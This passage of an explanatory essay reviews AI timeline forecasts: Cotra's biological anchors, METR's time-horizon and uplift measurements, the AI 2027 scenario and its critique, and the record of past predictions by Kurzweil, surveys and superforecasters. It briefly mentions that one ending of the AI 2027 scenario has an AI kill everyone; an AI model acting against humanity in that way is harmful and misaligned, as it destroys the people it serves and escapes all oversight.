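|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Learning from tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Learning from tasks that take between minutes and days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Learning from tasks that take between days and years | 15% |
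| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the probability to the possibility that none of these estimates was right. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra estimated that evolution took around 10⁴¹ operations, which is 10¹⁷ times more.

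The three neural network anchors, which had most of the weight, differ only in how long the AI has to act before its performance can be measured. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, but a research plan may take months to check. If, for illustration, training takes 10¹⁵ examples and the network runs at 10¹⁶ operations per second, one-second examples need 10³¹ operations in total. Hour-long examples need 3.6 × 10³⁴, and month-long examples need about 2.6 × 10³⁷. The length of the task can therefore change the total more than a millionfold, and Cotra had little evidence about which length was right.

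She then estimated when the required computation would become affordable. She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she assumed that number would double every two and a half years. She also expected some company to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and the largest training budget to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of American GDP.

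By 2050, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. If the American economy grew by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP would be about $500 billion, which would buy 2 × 10³² operations. If algorithms were a thousand times as efficient as in 2020, this would be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is enough for the one-hour tasks in the example above but not for the one-month tasks. Cotra ran this comparison for every year and every anchor, and got a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. She thought the median could reasonably be anywhere from 2040 to 2080 under more aggressive or more cautious assumptions.

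Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and more than doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2036, to 35%. She now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would count as transformative, because the remaining abilities would follow quickly. She also thought that training on short tasks might be enough to produce such an AI.

Karnofsky drew on Cotra's report, Davidson's work and surveys of AI researchers in his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century*. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He used "transformative AI" to mean systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

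### Objections to the anchors, and what happened

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost useless for estimating how much the other needs, just as an aeroplane doesn't need the same number of muscle fibres as a bird. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and arrived at 2010. Yudkowsky also thought the decisive algorithms had probably not been invented yet, which would make any calculation based on the methods of 2020 irrelevant. Karnofsky replied that he used the report to put rough bounds on the date, not to pick a year.

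People who expected AI to take longer objected, as Kurzweil's critics had, that affordable computation is no use without the right software and data. Cotra's wide range of anchors allows for some of this, but the range itself rests on judgement, and changing the weights in the table above moves the median by decades.

Her forecast of computation has been very accurate so far. She projected spending of a billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations, for the largest training run of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July, used 5 × 10²⁶.

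She underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Her rate would have made them about four times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, but at the 2.5-fold a year that Tadepalli estimates, they became almost a hundred times as efficient. Even so, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to only about 5 × 10²⁸ operations at 2020 efficiency, hundreds of thousands of times less than the one-hour example requires. AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, so nobody can say that this much computation was enough. But if AI does so within the next few years, the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors, which together had 45% of the weight, will have been much too high.

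### METR's time horizon

Cotra had to use the brain because the AI systems of 2020 could do very little useful work on their own. By 2025, AI systems could do enough for researchers to measure it directly. In March 2025, METR published its time horizon measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Across models released between 2019 and 2025, that length doubled about every seven months.

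METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The estimated doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Forecasters who extend the trend have to choose among these rates. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about five doublings beyond that of Opus 4.5. Models would reach it in July 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle rate and February 2027 at the fastest.

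The measurements are less certain than the neat trend makes them look. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. Changing the set of tasks also lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. And an AI that succeeds half the time on a day-long task may still be a poor replacement for a person who would notice their own mistakes.

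Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A test stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of it, so the time horizon became less useful to forecasters.

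### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, leads the organisation, and his co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. The scenario follows a fictional American company month by month. In March 2027 the company develops a superhuman coder, which speeds up its research about fivefold. It develops a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills everyone.

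The authors thought 2027 was plausible, but it was not any author's median forecast. They supported the date with a computer model that simulated many possible futures, drawing uncertain inputs at random. One version started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, doubling every four and a half months, and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought the horizon would need to reach ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought a month and a half would be enough.

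That disagreement is very large, but it mattered little because each forecaster gave about 40% of the probability to a superexponential curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold from early 2025, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
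|---|---|---|
| A month and a half of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The doubling times in the last column add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve meets Ord's Zeno condition and the horizon becomes infinite before 2029. In June 2025, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique centred on this. The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

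The 10% figure matters far more. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and after 30 months if each takes 15% less. The original model used 10% in every simulation, so its range of forecasts left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. titotal also found little reason to prefer this curve to any other that rises faster than an exponential. With only eleven data points, two three-parameter curves fitted about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

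Another objection was that the model overstated how much AI speeds up research. Running it backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped it up by between 3% and 30%. The model's second version, which the forecasters preferred, was supposed to start from scores on a set of research engineering tasks. titotal found that the code never used the curve fitted to those scores. The forecasters had entered their own dates for that step instead.

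Lifland read a draft of the critique and accepted several of its points. He let the 10% figure vary in an updated model, dropped an argument about release delays that actually pointed towards slower growth, and agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent what the simulations produced. He still thought such modelling was worthwhile, whereas titotal thought that a model with so many parameters and so little data only disguises its authors' guesses. That's a fair description of the first version, but a forecaster without a model still has to guess, and titotal couldn't have found the errors without the code.

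In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model. The new forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later, mainly because the project assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research.

### From time horizons to coding speed

The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

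Both forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier in April, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change shows how much the forecast still depended on what a time horizon means in practice, which data about doubling times can't settle.

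For this reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added another method in August. They asked how many times faster AI makes the coders at leading companies, a number they call uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The time until coding is fully automated is then

doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

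Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. In the table, one of his guesses changes at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
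| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues prefer this to time horizons because people disagree less about the uplift needed. The last row supports their view, since raising the requirement by 60% adds only four months. Current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo uses 2 as a compromise.

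The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

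People are poor judges of how much AI helps them work. In METR's early 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much, but one that grew with the enthusiasm around each new model would. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every seven months. But they expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, the multiplier would take about seven years to go from 2 to 20.

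Experiments provide firmer evidence on a narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable group matched the Opus group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result doesn't rely on participants' estimates of their own productivity, but it comes from a pilot study of a single task and compares the two models with each other rather than with unaided work.

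The full August model combined uplift with time horizons and company revenue, and each forecaster then adjusted the result. Kokotajlo's median became November 2027, Lifland's January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's January 2029. Their ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

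These models all predicted that AI would eventually speed up AI research, but outsiders had no good measurement of how much it already had. METR obtained one by sending staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

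According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

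METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it soon might.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR disclosed that the removed material included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research speed, and details of possible bottlenecks and of forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its conclusions and list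 the kinds of evidence it had seen. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looks only at the published scores of released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't test those models, which makes METR's access more important and its conclusion harder to replicate.

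In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only research labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at a faster rate since the acceleration began, so Cotra guesses that research labour would now have to rise about tenfold.

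She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly consistent uplift of about 12-fold, although forecasters had been discounting their earlier reports. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, far sooner than the median of 2050 she reached in 2020.

The guess of 80% may be too high. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but experiments use compute too. A company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take 7.4 times as much labour.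 If research compute grows in step with labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for growth in research compute brings AI's share below 50%.

Progress that depends on more computing power for experiments is more exposed to the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. That matters for future progress even if AI indirectly caused the acceleration, by making researchers faster and so giving Anthropic a reason to buy the extra computing power.

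### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At this milestone, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace programmers, so comparing the dates alone understates how much their forecasts have changed since August.

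| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

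METR's report was the largest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. METR's own figure was 1.9, and counting only 80% of the increase above 1 gives 1.72. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then tried several ways of forecasting from the new figure and from other recent data.

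| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
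| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence because most of them rely on data from the same company over the same year or so. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary burst, nearly all of their dates will be too early. But the first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

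The last method is the most fragile. It keeps the small minority of simulations that match METR's estimate and discards the rest, which treats the speed-up of 1.7 as if it were known. A forecaster might instead start with a 4% probability that the speed-up is that large. If the forecaster thinks METR's findings are five times as likely with a speed-up that large as without one, the probability rises to only 17%. If the findings are fifty times as likely, it rises to 68%. How far the forecaster should update therefore depends on how strong the findings are, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would help an outsider judge that.

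When something seems to happen that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They found that the date moves later if they also require the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because most of those that reach 1.7 by November have been accelerating more quickly than that.

The condition about deliberate slowdowns will make the forecast harder to test. Its authors published it quickly because they want companies to pause, followed by an international agreement, and they don't think anyone is on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. If governments or companies take that advice and no such system exists by the end of 2027, the missed date won't show whether the model was right about how fast AI could have advanced.

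## How accurate singularity and AI forecasts have been

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The doomsday that von Foerster predicted for November 2026 did not happen. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast could still prove correct. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will take at least another year to test.

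### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasters name ambiguous milestones. Kurzweil told the TED conference in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum points out that this was false if he meant it literally, and had already come true in 2005 if he only meant that people would carry small computers.

Forecasters who predict distant dates don't find out whether they were right, so they can't learn from their mistakes. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared AI forecasting with the tasks experts tend to do best, which recur, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. Human-level AI arrives only once, so forecasters get neither repetition nor quick feedback, although they can break the problem into parts, as Cotra did. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting progress that takes steady work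 and money, and bad at predicting progress that needs new ideas. Cotra's 2020 report fits this pattern, since her forecast of computing power was accurate and her forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low.

Probability forecasts are fairer than single dates, but testing them takes many questions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. They score 0.01 and 0.36 if it doesn't arrive by then, and 0.81 and 0.16 if it does. Luck would mostly cancel out across a hundred unrelated questions, but one question can't show which forecaster is better.

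People also remember forecasts selectively, with sceptics recalling the failures and admirers the successes. A fair score would include every forecast a person made, with the wording, deadline and method of judging fixed in advance. Someone other than the forecaster would judge the results and compare them with a simple alternative, such as assuming that existing trends continue. The roboticist Rodney Brooks meets several of these conditions, although he judges his own forecasts. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050, and he began marking them publicly once a year with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

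### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance, and used his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years".

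The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years or more. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, given in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by everyone else. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than amateurs, and that both groups' predictions resembled the 15 that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs was based on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that their dataset had no column for expertise. They seem to have used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake,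 and Armstrong redid the analysis, grouping people by what they worked on.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but people who worked on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may have known more about AGI, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that career. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

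AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the comparison with failed predictions is also flawed. Suppose that in each of 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2012, all four of the 10-year predictions had failed, but only three of the 20-year ones and two of the 30-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even if forecasters' habits never change. If the two sets look the same, later forecasters must have predicted differently from earlier ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

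The clustering itself has held up better. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and unsuitable entries and added some new ones, leaving 65 predictions. People writing before and after 2000 expected to wait about equally long, which suggests that they paid little attention to AI's progress. But a constant wait can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year will, until it arrives, always give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years.

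AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. The famous optimists of the field's early days were probably not typical. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, but when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was 50 years. Michie doesn't appear to have offered them any option between 20 and 50 years, so the true median could have been lower.

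### Do people predict salvation within their own lifetimes?

In 1993, Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. She found that each had predicted it would happen at about the time they turned seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, later proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date that would still let the forecaster benefit.

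Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied. Only 12, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people placed AI at the end of their own lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a 30-year-old would expect to wait about forty years longer than a 70-year-old.

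That is good evidence against the law as a general account of AI forecasts, but weaker evidence about people who hope technology will save them from death, because the dataset also includes people who fear AI or have no personal stake in it. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, which fits the pattern fairly well. But he is only one example, and a person who hopes for a particular date can still be right about it.

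### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil made enough predictions for specific years that people can score them as a group. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

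Armstrong asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions and published their verdicts in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Nine people rated statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false, as did a separate group from Youtopia, a volunteering site. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers.

| Scored by | Predictions for | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
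|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Part of the gap comes from how Kurzweil treats dates. He counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true within a few years of the predicted date, because his critics usually say he is wrong by decades or centuries. IEEE Spectrum finds this odd in someone who took up forecasting to get the timing of his inventions right. But this rule covers only 12 predictions, and he would still score 78% without it, so most of the gap must have other causes.

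A larger part seems to come from how he reads his own words.

| Prediction for 2009 | What Kurzweil counted as meeting it | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | Music players clipped to sleeves, phones in pockets, jackets with pockets for gadgets | Correct |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Cameras, music players and phones | Correct |
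| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Devices on a nearby desk, with each processor core soon counting separately | Essentially correct |
| A top supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion operations per second | A machine that IBM planned to start in 2012 | Essentially correct |

Scores also depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in an earlier tally and 147 in a later one, while Armstrong counted 172 statements. If a passage contains four claims and the last three depend on the first, one mistake can count as either one failure or four. Splitting a prediction can also raise Kurzweil's score. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil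 scored 50% even though the technology hadn't arrived.

*Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* told Armstrong's volunteers to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would have counted as true. It also told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely, which became true for a while in 2020 for reasons unrelated to his argument.

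In *Futurist predictions*, Luu rated Kurzweil only 7% accurate, using a list of predictions from Wikipedia. He rated the economist Bryan Caplan 100% accurate, but Caplan mostly makes cautious bets against other people's bold claims. Accuracy percentages therefore mean little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were, and nobody recorded in 1999 how likely other people thought Kurzweil's were. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself, which seems fair for the 2009 predictions, though the results for 2019 are worse.

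The kinds of predictions Kurzweil got wrong may matter more than his overall score. Virtual reality and carbon nanotube chips didn't arrive on time, while speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks did. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. This is surprising because his theory is mainly about hardware. It is also more encouraging for his 2029 forecast of human-level AI, which depends largely on software, than for his forecast of a merger with machines, which depends on nanobots.

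### The bet with Kapor

Unlike most of Kurzweil's predictions, his $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor has precise terms, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with each of four candidates, three people and one computer. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. Kurzweil wins if, by the end of 2029, a computer convinces at least two judges that it is human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

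The bet is still open. In 2014, the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long run of dubious claims. A much stronger claim came in 2025. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* describes an experiment in which people chatted with both OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a human, then had to pick out the human. When the researchers told the model to adopt a suitable persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

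Those conversations also lasted about five minutes, and a judge with two hours can probe much further for gaps in memory or changes in personality. People still disagree about whether language models have passed the test at all, as Rapaport (2026) recounts. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in answer to a question Barnett (2020) had posted in the site's *Longbets series*. A win would show that he was right about conversation, but not that the computer could do every job. Kurzweil himself, though, treats the test as a measure of human-level intelligence.

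### Surveys of AI researchers

People with exciting forecasts are the most likely to publish them, and surveys are a way around this problem. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. It asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast for each question reaches a 50% chance.

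| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI that can do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the last two surveys. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the old complaint that AI is always twenty years away, which Quiggin repeated in October 2026 under the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". If the complaint fully described the forecasts, the date would move a year later every year.

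The answers also depend heavily on the question. In 2023 the researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. They also gave earlier dates when asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching a milestone than when asked how likely it was to do so by a given year. Many of them probably had no settled view before AI Impacts asked. *2022 AI expert survey results* warns that a 2019 survey by other researchers changed the definition of human-level AI, so its dates aren't directly comparable. A reader wondered whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo on the survey had influenced who replied, and the survey team had no data on that.

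Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could write one in late 2022.

### Superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether their skill carried over to AI. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the relevant fields. Participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers.

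The institute checked the first results in 2025. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks, including when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median AI expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

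These errors deserve some weight because the institute wrote the questions in advance and recorded everyone's answers. But the four questions are closely related, since language models improved at mathematics and general knowledge for much the same reasons, so the errors are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The experts did better, but they still expected slower progress than occurred.

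*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of its AI panel. Both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than the panel had expected in the summer of 2025. The institute also asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates aren't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027 milestone, which covers only AI research, but the disagreement is still very large. The panel's past errors suggest that its dates could again be too late.

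### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described. They revised this to about 75% in July, when more data had come in, and to between 70% and 90% in August. Like Kurzweil, they graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of their verdicts and concluded that their scenario had been too fast.

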